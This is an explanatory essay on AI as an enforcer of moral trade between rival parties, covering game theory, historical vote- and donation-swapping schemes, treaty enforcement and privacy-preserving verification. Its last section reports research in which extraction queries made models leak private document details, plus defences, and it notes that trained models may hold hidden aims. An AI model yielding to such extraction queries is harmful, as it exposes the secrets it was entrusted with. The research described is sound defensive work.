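# Advanced AI as an Enforcer of Moral Trade

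## What moral trade is and why there is so little of it

Moral trade is a bargain between people who disagree about right and wrong. Each side gives up something it thinks matters less in exchange for something it thinks matters more, so both believe the trade makes the world better. Such bargains are very rare, though people make ordinary ones all the time. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think advanced AI could change that. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-run future is likely to be, they write that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could get around the lack of mutual trust by enabling "iron-clad contracts". They also expect AI delegates to find deals that nobody had thought of and to make them very easy to arrange.

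The argument assumes that mistrust is a large part of why there is so little moral trade today. People have tried to set up moral trades, with votes and with money, and some have explained where they got stuck, so anyone can check this assumption against the record.

In the standard account, *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". A trade that both parties think improves the world is not necessarily a moral trade. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, both may think the world is better off, but the swap works because one had a spare car and the other had a web designer. Their moral views could be identical. Even two people who share a moral theory can sometimes make a moral trade, if the theory gives each of them a special duty to their own family, because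 those duties are to different families.

### Two deals

Ord's first example concerns two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He eats meat most of the time because it is a bit more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. Each finds the other slightly exasperating, Victoria because Paul would lose so little by giving up meat, and Paul because Victoria gives only about $100 a year to fight poverty. So they agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian, and that either can call off the deal at any time.

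Neither Victoria nor Paul has changed their mind. Victoria would never have given that much for the sake of the poor alone, but for a modest sum she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. By putting up with a small inconvenience, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year sent to a cause he cares about.

In the other example, the parties want opposite things. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity that is fighting a gun control bill in Congress, and her coworker Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports it. A colleague points out that the two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, which they both like. Both think $2,000 for Oxfam is better than $1,000 for each side of the gun control debate.

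The planned donations needn't be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could cancel $1,000 on each side and leave him $9,000 for gun control. They can also disagree about whose charity is more effective. In Ord's example, each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then thinks the two $1,000 gifts would leave her side ahead by the equivalent of $500. The deal puts $2,000 into Oxfam instead, so she should accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her gun rights charity, and the same reasoning applies to Christopher.

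More generally, suppose a donor thinks a dollar to the opposing charity undoes a fraction *r* of the good done by a dollar to their own. Redirecting equal gifts from both sides to Oxfam is worthwhile for that donor if a dollar to Oxfam does more than (1 − *r*)/2 times as much good as a dollar to their own charity. Even a donor who thinks the opposing charity has no effect (*r* = 0) should agree if Oxfam is more than half as good as their own charity, because the deal also sends the opponent's money to Oxfam.

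Rebecca and Christopher's deal is what Ord calls pure moral trade, in which both parties regard the result as morally better. He calls other cases mixed. For example, Victoria could pay a stranger to stop eating meat, so that she gets what she sees as a moral improvement and the stranger gets the cash. Ord thinks moral trade is possible whether moral disagreement is more like a disagreement about facts or more like a clash of desires. Ordinary trade can arise from either kind of difference. Investors buy and sell shares because their beliefs differ, and children swap packed lunches because their tastes differ.

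Both deals depend on a comparison with the default, which is what each party would do without a deal. Ord plots every option open to the pair, including the default, as a point on a graph. One axis shows how good the option is on one party's moral view, and the other shows how good it is on the other party's. Both parties will freely accept a deal only if it is a Pareto improvement on the default, meaning better on at least one view and worse on neither. Each party's gain from trade is how much higher the deal scores than the default on that party's axis.

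Sometimes no such point exists until the parties create new options. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on a moral project of their own. They would get much more done together, but each would slightly rather work alone than join the other's project. Suppose each values working alone at 10, teaming up on their own project at 18, and teaming up on the other's project at 9. Neither way of teaming up is a Pareto improvement over working alone. But a coin toss between the two has an expected value of 13.5 for each person, so both should prefer it. A side payment can also make teaming up better for both, if the person whose project is chosen moves some of their charitable giving to a cause the other picks.

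### Why trust is harder to come by than at the greengrocer's

Once the coin has landed, the loser would do better to go home, which is worth 10, than to keep the bargain, which is worth 9. Rebecca faces a similar choice. After Christopher has sent his $1,000 to Oxfam, she can do better by her own values by giving hers to the gun rights charity, provided she still rates it above Oxfam, and Christopher can work this out in advance.

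Moral trade requires factual trust, Ord's name for confidence that the other party is doing what it agreed to do. Shoppers need some of it too, since the banknote might be forged or the apples might go off sooner than the greengrocer suggested. But they exchange the fruit and money on the spot, and custom prevents most of the remaining cheating, which is usually too minor for the police. Paul, however, has to keep his side of the bargain over years of meals, most of which Victoria will never see. She can ask him whether he has kept it, and he can ask for her donation receipts at the end of the tax year. If enough is at stake, they could each put down a deposit that they would forfeit by cheating. Ord thinks measures like these can help a lot.

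He also points out that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have the most natural reason to want moral trade, since they typically don't mind who brings a good result about. Yet on most forms of consequentialism, it would be wrong to keep one's side of a deal if nobody could enforce it and no reputation were at stake. Someone with a rigid rule against breaking promises is a safer partner. The people who most want to trade may therefore be the ones who most need an enforcer.

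Even with perfect proof that Paul has stopped eating meat, Victoria could still worry that he would have stopped anyway, in which case she would gain nothing from the deal. She needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust, or confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing without the deal. This problem almost never comes up in shops. As Jeff Kaufman, blogging as jefftk, observes in *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), nobody buying milk worries that the store would otherwise have given it away.

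This kind of trust is much harder to build. Receipts don't help, and Ord thinks contract law is powerless, because the dispute is about what would have happened without the trade. Paul may not know the answer himself. He might be fairly sure that he wasn't about to give up meat this year, but not know whether he would have within ten years. A long relationship gives both sides a reason to keep their word, but each passing year makes it harder to tell what they would have done otherwise. Friends can believe each other's honest guesses about this, but they also tend to want what the other wants, which makes it more likely that they would have done the favour for free.

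Kaufman notes that when counterfactual trust does matter in ordinary trade, the case usually looks like extortion. Suppose a homeowner plans to add a second storey that will block a neighbour's view of the sea, and offers to drop the plan for a payment. If the homeowner really wants the extra storey, but wants it less than the neighbour wants the view, the payment leaves both better off. If the homeowner made up the plan to get paid, it is extortion. The two cases look the same to the neighbour. Kaufman worries that a thriving market in vegetarianism would lead people to eat meat only so that they could sell a promise to stop.

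Ord also sees the danger that people will learn to hold out for payment. He thinks it could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas but would hardly make things worse overall, since people who believed their offers did harm would stop making them. That seems a bit hasty, because each buyer decides separately whether an offer is worth making, while the harm from teaching people to hold out falls mostly on other buyers.

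### What happened when people tried

The oldest examples come from parliaments. An independent senator who holds the balance of power backs several of the government's major bills, and in return the government passes the policy the senator cares about most. Ord counts this common arrangement as moral trade. It avoids most of the problems described above because each side needs to trust the other only until both votes are cast, everyone can see how a legislator voted, and a senator's speeches give a fair idea of how they would have voted without a deal.

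In the 2000 US presidential election, some voters in safe states preferred Al Gore, some in swing states preferred Ralph Nader, and many in both groups liked George W. Bush least. If two such voters swapped votes, Gore gained a vote in a state where it might matter. Nader lost nothing, because he was seeking the 5 percent of the national vote that would qualify him for federal funding, and a vote in any state counted toward it. In 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair let thousands of people post offers and find a match.

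California's secretary of state threatened two of the 2000 sites with prosecution, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the swappers in *Porter v. Bowen* (Judge Fisher, 2007). JURIST's *US appeals court rules California wrong to shut down 2000 vote-swapping websites* (2007) reported that the court found the sites and the swaps to be constitutionally protected speech and rejected the state's arguments about fraud and corruption. The protection covers swaps "when conducted honestly and without money changing hands", in a line that Ord quotes. The full court declined to rehear the case in March 2008, over three dissents, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Petition for Rehearing En Banc*.

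Even when a vote swap is legal, either partner can cheat, and the secret ballot means that nobody will find out. The British site Swap My Vote's *FAQ* tells users "you are responsible for trusting your partner" and asks them not to photograph their ballots. The site does require a verified phone number, and on election day it sends each user a link for telling their partner that they have voted, but the link is no evidence of whom they voted for. People swap anyway, in modest numbers. On the eve of the 2024 US election, Swap Your Vote (2024) said it had matched over 8,000 voters. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Swap Your Vote* (2024) explains that undecided left-leaning voters in swing states pledged to back Kamala Harris, and in exchange people in uncompetitive states pledged a protest vote. The guide's entry, last modified in July 2026, still lists the tool as active.

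Money is easier to police than votes, which makes Repledge a more instructive case. Eric Zolt and Jonathan DiBenedetto built it for the 2012 election so that party donors could make the same kind of trade as Rebecca and Christopher. FEC's *AO 2015-08* (2015), a notice from the Federal Election Commission, which regulates US campaign money, gives an example. If members pledge $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the opponent, the matching $700 from each side goes to charities the members have chosen, for a total of $1,400, and the remaining $300 goes to the candidate with more support. Pledge drives would last one to two weeks, with a hold on each member's credit card until the end. This addresses the problem of factual trust reasonably well, since no one can withdraw a pledge after seeing what the other side did.

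The FEC's *Advisory opinion request 2012-08* (2012) records that in May 2012 the commissioners did not reach the four votes needed to approve Repledge's plan. Ord's paper, published in October 2015, ends its account there. The next month, the commission approved a version for the 2016 presidential race. Eric Neyman, a graduate student who wanted to build something similar, talked to Zolt and DiBenedetto. His *Getting money out of politics and into charity* reports that Repledge still never got past testing, mainly because of legal obstacles. The parties would lose money and very likely sue, and Zolt thought such lawsuits would be dangerous even with the commission's approval, because people could interpret the ruling in different ways. He estimated that creating such a platform would cost about $250,000.

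Neyman and two students went ahead with their own version, which they called Pact. Neyman wrote in *Status update* that by April 2021 they had consulted several lawyers and the legal questions were "far from resolved". In an April 2025 comment on *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he says that Pact failed too, mainly because everyone involved had something more important to do. He adds that he hears from somebody with the same plan every year or so.

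Repledge and Pact give only weak support to the idea that mistrust is what prevents moral trade. Repledge had trouble with campaign finance law, Pact no longer had people with time for it, and neither lasted long enough for cheating to become the problem. An iron-clad contract would not have stopped the parties' lawyers from getting involved. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to make search and paperwork easier, which might have helped both projects more.

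The trust problem shows up most clearly in newer schemes. The Double Impact Project, the subject of that LessWrong post, pools Republican and Democratic donations and cancels them in the same way. The post's author wondered in 2025 why it hadn't taken off. One commenter pointed to a difficulty that arises even if every member is honest. If both campaigns had $1 billion in the pool and all of it canceled, a single donor who gave $1 million directly to their own side would pay for the only advertising in the race. Staying outside therefore becomes more tempting as the pool cancels more money.

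DuelGood, a recently launched nonprofit, does this for causes instead of candidates. In its example, Alice would have given $100 to Planned Parenthood and Bob $100 to the conservative Christian group Focus on the Family, and the $200 goes instead to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The first reply to DuelGood's *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations* raised the problem of counterfactual trust. Someone who supports gun rights, but was going to give $100 to GiveWell's charities anyway, can route the gift through DuelGood and cancel $100 of gun control donations without giving up anything. The founders answered that GiveWell's charities still end up with an extra $100. That is true, but the honest donor on the other side has given up a gun control donation and got nothing in return. Years earlier, *Repledge++*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016),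 had warned that donors might misstate their priorities to tilt the outcome.

Another commenter, Jason, argued that this would get worse over time because swindlers have a stronger reason to sign up than honest donors. An honest donor gives up a sure gift to their own cause for a chance of blocking one to the other side, while a swindler gives up nothing. Repledge planned to take the money in advance and send any unmatched part to the donor's political cause, but this only partly helps. Suppose a donor always meant to give $500 to a gun rights group and $500 to GiveWell. They put $500 through the site, see which of the two receives it, and send their other $500 to the one that didn't. Their giving ends up as planned and every payment is genuine, but if the site found them a match, a stranger has dropped a $500 gift to gun control in exchange for nothing. DuelGood's founders conceded that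 they may never fully solve this, and that the idea may not work at scale if enough people game the system.

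## Why rivals break agreements and what an enforcer changes

Rebecca and Christopher, who agreed to give $1,000 each to Oxfam instead of to opposite sides of the gun control fight, don't need a website to make their deal. They do need to keep it, and some made-up numbers show why that is hard. Suppose that $1,000 for the gun rights charity is worth 10 to Rebecca, $1,000 for the gun control charity is worth −10, and $1,000 for Oxfam is worth 6. Each outcome is then worth this much to her:

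| | Christopher pays Oxfam | Christopher pays gun control |
|---|---|---|
| Rebecca pays Oxfam | 12 | −4 |
| Rebecca pays gun rights | 16 | 0 |

Rebecca gets 4 more by breaking the deal, whatever Christopher does. If his values mirror hers, the same is true for him, so both break it and each gets 0 when they could have had 12. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They write T for the temptation to cheat a partner who keeps the deal (16 here), R for the reward when both keep it (12), P for the punishment when both break it (0) and S for the sucker's payoff when only the partner breaks it (−4). The dilemma arises whenever T > R > P > S. It is the simplest form of a commitment problem, in which a deal fails even though both sides want it now, because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can bind that side.

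By Rebecca's own values, the extra 4 is more good done in the world, so she isn't being selfish. If she is one of the consequentialists Ord warns about, appealing to her conscience could make things worse.

### When repetition is enough

Suppose the two of them face the same choice every year and check each other's receipts. The simplest strategy is to keep the deal until the other person breaks it and then never deal with them again. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much next year's result counts compared with this year's, including the chance that there will be no next year. Keeping the deal forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth T once and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, and that simplifies to

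δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For Rebecca, this is 4/16, or 0.25. She should keep the deal even if it has only a 30 percent chance of coming up again each year. Many trades between friends or regular partners probably pass this test without an enforcer.

The result depends on neither side knowing which round will be the last. If both know that the deal ends in 2030, both will break it in 2030. Neither then has anything to lose by breaking it in 2029, and the reasoning runs back to the first year. It also depends on the victim still being able to hit back. Suppose that one successful breach puts the victim out of action, so that the cheat gets some amount W in every later round instead of P. Keeping the deal now pays only when

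R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δW.

If T and W are both larger than R, no value of δ satisfies this. Patience, which normally supports cooperation, doesn't help here, because a patient cheat gives more weight to the many years of W that follow.

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Tit-for-tat doesn't solve the problem, however long they expect to be neighbours, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

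### Why states cannot bind themselves

Fearon asks why states go to war when, because war is costly, there should always be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer. One reason he gives is that states hide their strength and bluff about it. The other is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even between states that understand each other's strength and motives perfectly.

One version of the problem arises when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose state A would win a war 70 percent of the time if it attacked first and 40 percent of the time if B did, and that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of a tenth of the prize. A will attack unless peace gives it at least 60 percent of the prize, and B will attack unless peace gives it at least 50 percent. No split can satisfy both, because those shares add up to more than the whole. If they attacked at the same moment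 with even odds, each could expect only 40 percent after losses from fighting, so both would accept an even split if somebody could enforce it. In general, no peaceful split can hold by itself when the first-strike advantage (30 points here) is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting (20 points).

Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. He finds that even in July 1914, leaders who held extreme views about striking first did not reason this way. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes other causes of war more dangerous, because it leaves fewer settlements that would hold.

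He takes the case of a rising power more seriously. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefit at 0.9 times this year's, so owning all of it forever is worth 10. State A has a 40 percent chance of winning a war this year and 70 percent from next year on. Each side loses 2 by fighting, and the winner takes everything.

If B attacks now, it can expect 60 percent of 10, minus 2, which is 4. A can expect 2. Both would do better by splitting the prize evenly every year, which is worth 5 to each. But from next year, fighting will be worth only 1 to B, so A will be able to demand 90 percent and B will have to accept. The most A can credibly offer B now is the whole prize this year and a tenth of it each year afterwards, worth 1.9 in total. B attacks because that is less than the 4 it expects from fighting now.

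In this example, B fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, rather than an attack. A would gladly promise an even split but has no way to bind itself to keep that promise.

Fearon thinks this problem contributed to the First World War, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself. German leaders were willing to risk a wider war partly because Russia was growing stronger. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

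A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the European custom of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. If the rising state doesn't give up some of its strength, the two sides need a third party that can guarantee the deal.

### How large a bond has to be

An enforcer can penalize parties for breaking an agreement rather than force them to keep it. Contract law does not force an actor to make a film, as Ord points out, but it makes backing out expensive. A bond works the same way. Each party places something of value beyond its own control and forfeits it by breaking the deal.

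Let g be what a party gains by breaking the deal, and B the size of its bond. The enforcer takes the bond from a party that breaks the deal with probability p. With probability q, it makes a mistake and takes the bond from a party that kept the deal. Breaking the deal is then worth g − pB on average, and keeping it is worth −qB. So keeping the deal pays when

(p − q)B ≥ g.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give the equivalent condition for fines. A person breaks the law only if the gain exceeds the difference between the expected fine for breaking it and the expected fine for obeying it. Both kinds of mistake therefore weaken deterrence, because letting off the guilty lowers the first expected fine and punishing the innocent raises the second.

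Suppose the gain from cheating is 100. The table compares a poor enforcer (top row), a very good one (bottom row), and two that are good in only one respect.

| Chance of punishing a breach (p) | Chance of punishing an honest party (q) | Smallest bond that works | Honest party's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1,250 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 114 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,010 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 111 | 0.11 |

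Better detection accounts for nearly all of the drop in the bond from 1,250 to 114. Reducing false alarms hardly changes the bond but protects honest parties even more than better detection does. This is because the bond depends on the difference between p and q, whereas an honest party's expected loss under the smallest bond that works is g/(p/q − 1), which depends on their ratio.

The last column matters because honest people have to be willing to sign. If a moral trade is worth 20 more to each side than the default, the poor enforcer makes it not worth signing, since each honest party expects to lose 25 through mistakes. With the very good enforcer, they keep almost all of the 20. Polinsky and Shavell make a similar point about law: mistaken convictions discourage people from activities that benefit society.

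Ord suggests that a large enough sum in escrow could keep both sides honest even if cheating would probably go undetected. The arithmetic works up to a point. The economist Gary Becker used the same logic in a famous argument, discussed by Polinsky and Shavell, that a state can save on policing by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. But nobody can forfeit more than they own, so a person with savings of 500 could easily make the last deal in the table but not the first. Most people also dislike risk, so a 1 in 50 chance of losing 1,250 through no fault of their own would bother them more than a certain loss of 25.

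AI might therefore improve enforcement by catching more breaches, punishing fewer honest parties by mistake, and making larger bonds workable, either by holding them more securely or by imposing a penalty that no escrow agent could. A gain in one of these areas can only partly make up for a weakness in another. If an enforcer is as likely to punish honest parties as dishonest ones, no bond is large enough to deter breaches.

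### Deposits for a climate treaty

Each country pays for its own emission cuts, while all countries share the benefits, so each is tempted to leave the cutting to others. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the penalties for missing a target were not legally binding, and countries that failed to impose them faced no consequences. *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (Hovi, Greaker and colleagues, 2012) proposes that each country deposit a significant sum when it ratifies a new treaty and add to it every year until the period covered by its target begins. At the end of that period, a country would get the full deposit back if it had met its target, and would otherwise lose some or all of it.

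Unlike a fine, a deposit doesn't require anyone to make the offender pay, because the money has already left the country. Hovi and colleagues say the deposit should be at least as large as the cost of the promised cuts. This is the bond condition for an enforcer that never errs (p = 1 and q = 0), where B only has to match g. If the treaty's officials caught only half the cheats, the deposits would have to be twice as large.

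Jon Hovi himself did not expect governments to adopt the plan. In a Research Council of Norway article by Amundsen, Lie and colleagues (2014), *Effective climate agreement not likely*, he said that some key countries opposed strong enforcement on principle or because they knew they might be punished. China at the time would not accept even international monitoring of its emissions, and the UN's consensus rule let such countries block the idea. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* explains that countries confident of meeting their targets tend to want enforcement because it binds the others, while countries that doubt they can comply resist it. It suggests starting with a coalition of willing countries, adopting the enforcement rules, and only then bringing in the reluctant ones.

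A better enforcer would win over only some of the doubters. A government that means to comply but worries that its weak administration will miss the target faces something like a high q, and an enforcer that judged fault more discerningly might reassure it. A government that plans to cheat would like the treaty less as enforcement improved.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi thinks deposits could in principle secure a peace treaty too. He describes two countries that agree the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. The two could settle by giving it 60 percent of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and it might then come back for more. Money in escrow would give it something to lose if it did. Deposits are less reliable here than in a climate treaty, though, because a country that gains a big enough military lead might be able to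 seize them. Emission cuts cost a country a small part of its wealth, and skipping them doesn't give it that power.

### When the winner could take everything

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through an extreme case. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any work people can.) In it, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and AI is about to speed up technological progress enormously. Each country has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1, but they could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

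The example assumes that each country's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In base 10, the logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so a gamble with a 50% chance of 10,000 units and a 50% chance of 1 unit is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The deal offers each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

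This result depends heavily on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of resources. A government that valued resources in strict proportion to their amount would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and see no reason to give it up for 5,000. Some moral views work this way, such as those that hold that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. People who hold these views would need some other reason to share.

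Waiting also shrinks the gains. Forethought calculates how much would be left over after each side gets just enough to prefer a deal. At even odds, 9,800 of the 10,000 units are left over. That falls to 6,016 when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and to 879 at 99 percent. Each side will accept an even split only if its own chance of winning is below about 92 percent.

We can use the same number to tell when the deal will break. Suppose the two countries sign at even odds, and some years later the United States pulls ahead and could seize everything with 99 percent certainty. Keeping the deal is worth 3.70 to it (the logarithm of 5,000), and breaking it is worth 0.99 × 4, or 3.96. The United States now has a reason to cheat, even though it was sincere when it signed. China can foresee this, so it may refuse to rely on the deal, or try to attack while it still can, like the declining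 state in Fearon's model.

On these assumptions, the winner is only weakly tempted to break the deal. It already has 5,000 units, and doubling them adds only 0.30 to its satisfaction. An 8 percent chance of ending up with 1 unit would deter it. So an enforcer would need only a modest chance of ruining a country that broke the deal, not certainty of defeating it.

Ordinary penalties can't provide even that. Forethought notes that sanctions and a bad reputation lose their force against a country that would dominate everyone else by cheating. One problem with a bond is that neither country can put up more than the 10 units it has today, and nobody would give up 5,000 units to save 10. Forethought likewise notes that in private deals over future fortunes, escrow cannot hold wealth that its owner doesn't have yet.

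The second problem would remain even if both countries kept adding to their bonds as they grew, until each had thousands of units in escrow. The escrow agent has to be able to keep the bonds from the winner. If the winner can dominate everyone, it can dominate the agent too and take both bonds. In the bond condition, p then falls to zero, so pB is zero however large B is.

A country must therefore face the threat of a penalty before its lead becomes decisive. One of Forethought's suggestions is that the two powers grow in step, which would make the deal a repeated game again and let either retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each side can see the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The superpowers tried something similar with nuclear weapons. They used satellites and on-site inspections to check limits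 on each other's arsenals, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable to retaliation.

Forethought's author is unsure whether a deal this large could be enforced, but is more hopeful than not. One serious worry is that a country might secretly build the technologies it needed to break away. The other side could then discover the breach too late to punish it.

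## Checking that each side keeps the deal without exposing its secrets

A country that fears a secret build-up will want to inspect its rival's laboratories. The rival may refuse even if it is keeping the deal, because proof of compliance can be useful to an enemy. If a treaty limits each side to 100 missiles, inspectors can count the missiles at every base, but their side then also learns where to aim. Governments sometimes accept this risk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

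AI makes the dilemma worse. Unlike a missile inspector, who leaves without a missile, someone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, leaves with the model itself.

Private deals have the same problem on a smaller scale. Victoria, who gives money to fight poverty in exchange for Paul's vegetarianism, could check on him by reading his bank statements and following him to restaurants, but Paul might reasonably prefer no deal to being monitored this closely.

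### An inspector that forgets

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman imagine a future in which many conscious beings run on privately owned computers, where an owner could mistreat them without anyone noticing. They suggest that an AI inspector with full access to such a computer could report whether a crime was taking place and then erase its memories of the inspection, whereas a human inspector could only promise to keep quiet.

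They describe the idea in only a couple of sentences. Between rivals, it would take several steps:

1. The two sides agree on what counts as a breach and on the inspector's software. Bostrom and Shulman suggest making the source code public so that everyone can check how it works. (This may not reveal hidden aims in a trained model, which is a separate problem.)
2. Each side confirms that the copy doing the inspection is running the agreed software.
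3. The inspected side gives it access to everything, and it follows up whatever looks suspicious.
4. It reports "breach" or "no breach" and nothing else.
5. Someone wipes its memory while both sides watch.

A report limited to yes or no can leak only a little, but repeated answers add up. Twenty of them are enough to pick out one item from about a million, so a rival free to choose the questions could use them to find a submarine. The two sides therefore need to agree on the questions in advance.

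They also need somewhere to run the inspector. The inspected country could tamper with it if it ran on that country's computers, and it could leak secrets if it ran on the rival's. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the inspecting side supplies and guards the chips while the inspected side controls the room around them, so that it can block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit how much data leaves.

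Full access is less useful if the files are encrypted, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that cryptography could make some things easier to hide. A treaty could count a refusal to hand over the keys as a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can already treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating.

### Proofs and sealed chips

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a treaty forbids a country from keeping the same type of missile at two neighbouring bases, and the country has three types. It randomly labels the types A, B and C. For each base, it writes the letter of the missile type kept there on a card and seals the card in an envelope. The inspector picks two neighbouring bases and opens their envelopes. If the letters match, the country's plan breaks the rule. If they differ, the country reshuffles the labels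 and seals new envelopes, and the inspector picks again.

If a country is honest, the inspector sees only two different letters each round, which doesn't reveal where any type of missile is. A dishonest country is very likely to be caught. If there are 20 pairs of neighbouring bases, a bad plan has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposure each round, so its chance of going undetected for 200 rounds is at most 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. Real versions use cryptography instead of envelopes.

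But the proof covers only what is on the cards, so a country could prove that it has a lawful plan and then put its missiles somewhere else.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes two more weaknesses. First, a proof establishes only the claim the buyer specified. A buyer who wants a forklift but asks only for proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds on very little petrol could end up with an elephant. Second, the proven fact may itself be the secret. During the Second World War, just learning that the Americans had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

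Another approach uses secure hardware called a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that the machine's other software can't read or alter. Victoria and Paul could agree on a short program that runs inside one, reads Paul's shopping records and outputs only whether he has bought meat. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains remote attestation, which would let Victoria check that the right program is running.

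Victoria sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It then signs the hash and her number with a secret key protected by the hardware. Victoria checks the signature and compares the hash with one she has computed from the agreed program. If Paul has added a line that ignores bacon, the hashes won't match. The random number stops him from reusing last month's signature.

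Attestation verifies the program but not the records it reads, so Paul could still buy a steak with cash without being detected. It also can't show Victoria whether he would have given up meat anyway. She has to trust the chip's manufacturer too, which would be a lot to ask of the United States and China if they were the ones making a deal. Even honest manufacturers make mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in security technologies of this kind from Intel and its competitor AMD.

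If the forgetful inspector reports a breach and the accused country denies it, nobody can ask the inspector what it saw, because it has forgotten the evidence. Hashes could also help with this problem. In Duddu and He's system, the chip signs a hash of the private data it examined. A second inspector could use the hash to confirm that it had the same data, provided the accused country still had the data and was required to hand it over.

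All these methods need encryption and signatures that will stay secure for as long as the treaty lasts. A powerful enough quantum computer could break many of the schemes in use today. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published replacements, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signing messages. Both are secure only if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard even for a quantum computer, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

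Attestation could switch to the new signatures. Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on data without decrypting it. Its main schemes also use lattices, but with different settings, so confidence in the signatures doesn't automatically extend to them. A long-term treaty should let the parties replace an algorithm that starts to look weak. It should also require them to delete inspection data where they can, since a rival who copies encrypted files today can keep them until someone finds a way to read them.

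### A model as a private go-between

Many agreements depend on questions that are hard to write as an exact program, such as whether a laboratory is doing weapons research. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving such questions to an AI model that both sides trust. In one of its examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, and the business doesn't want to show anyone its code. They agree on a model, the exact wording of the question, what the model may read, and the two answers it may give, yes or no.

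This proposal is close to the forgetful inspector. It requires a model that keeps nothing from one use to the next and is honest and good enough at the task. Information must enter and leave only by the agreed routes, in a way that both sides can verify. Shumailov and colleagues thought in January 2025 that these conditions were only partly achievable. They imagine going as far as X-raying the chip to compare it with its blueprints, putting it in a metal cage that blocks signals, and cutting the power to clear its memory.

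They also tested whether a model could check solutions to graph three-colouring, the puzzle behind the missile example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35 percent of the time and recognised 14 percent of the correct solutions, so as an enforcer it would have rejected 86 percent of honest parties. It was a small model and is now very out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current AI. But the model did better when it wrote code to check the answer, and that still seems the right way to handle any question with an exact answer.

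In September 2026, Duddu and He reported a working prototype that ran three small open models inside secure hardware. The hardware alone did not stop the models from revealing secrets in their answers. When the models answered questions about a private document, queries designed to extract its sensitive details succeeded every time against two of the models and more than half the time against the third. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such queries and added another model to check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. After that, average leakage was 5 percent or less in every test.

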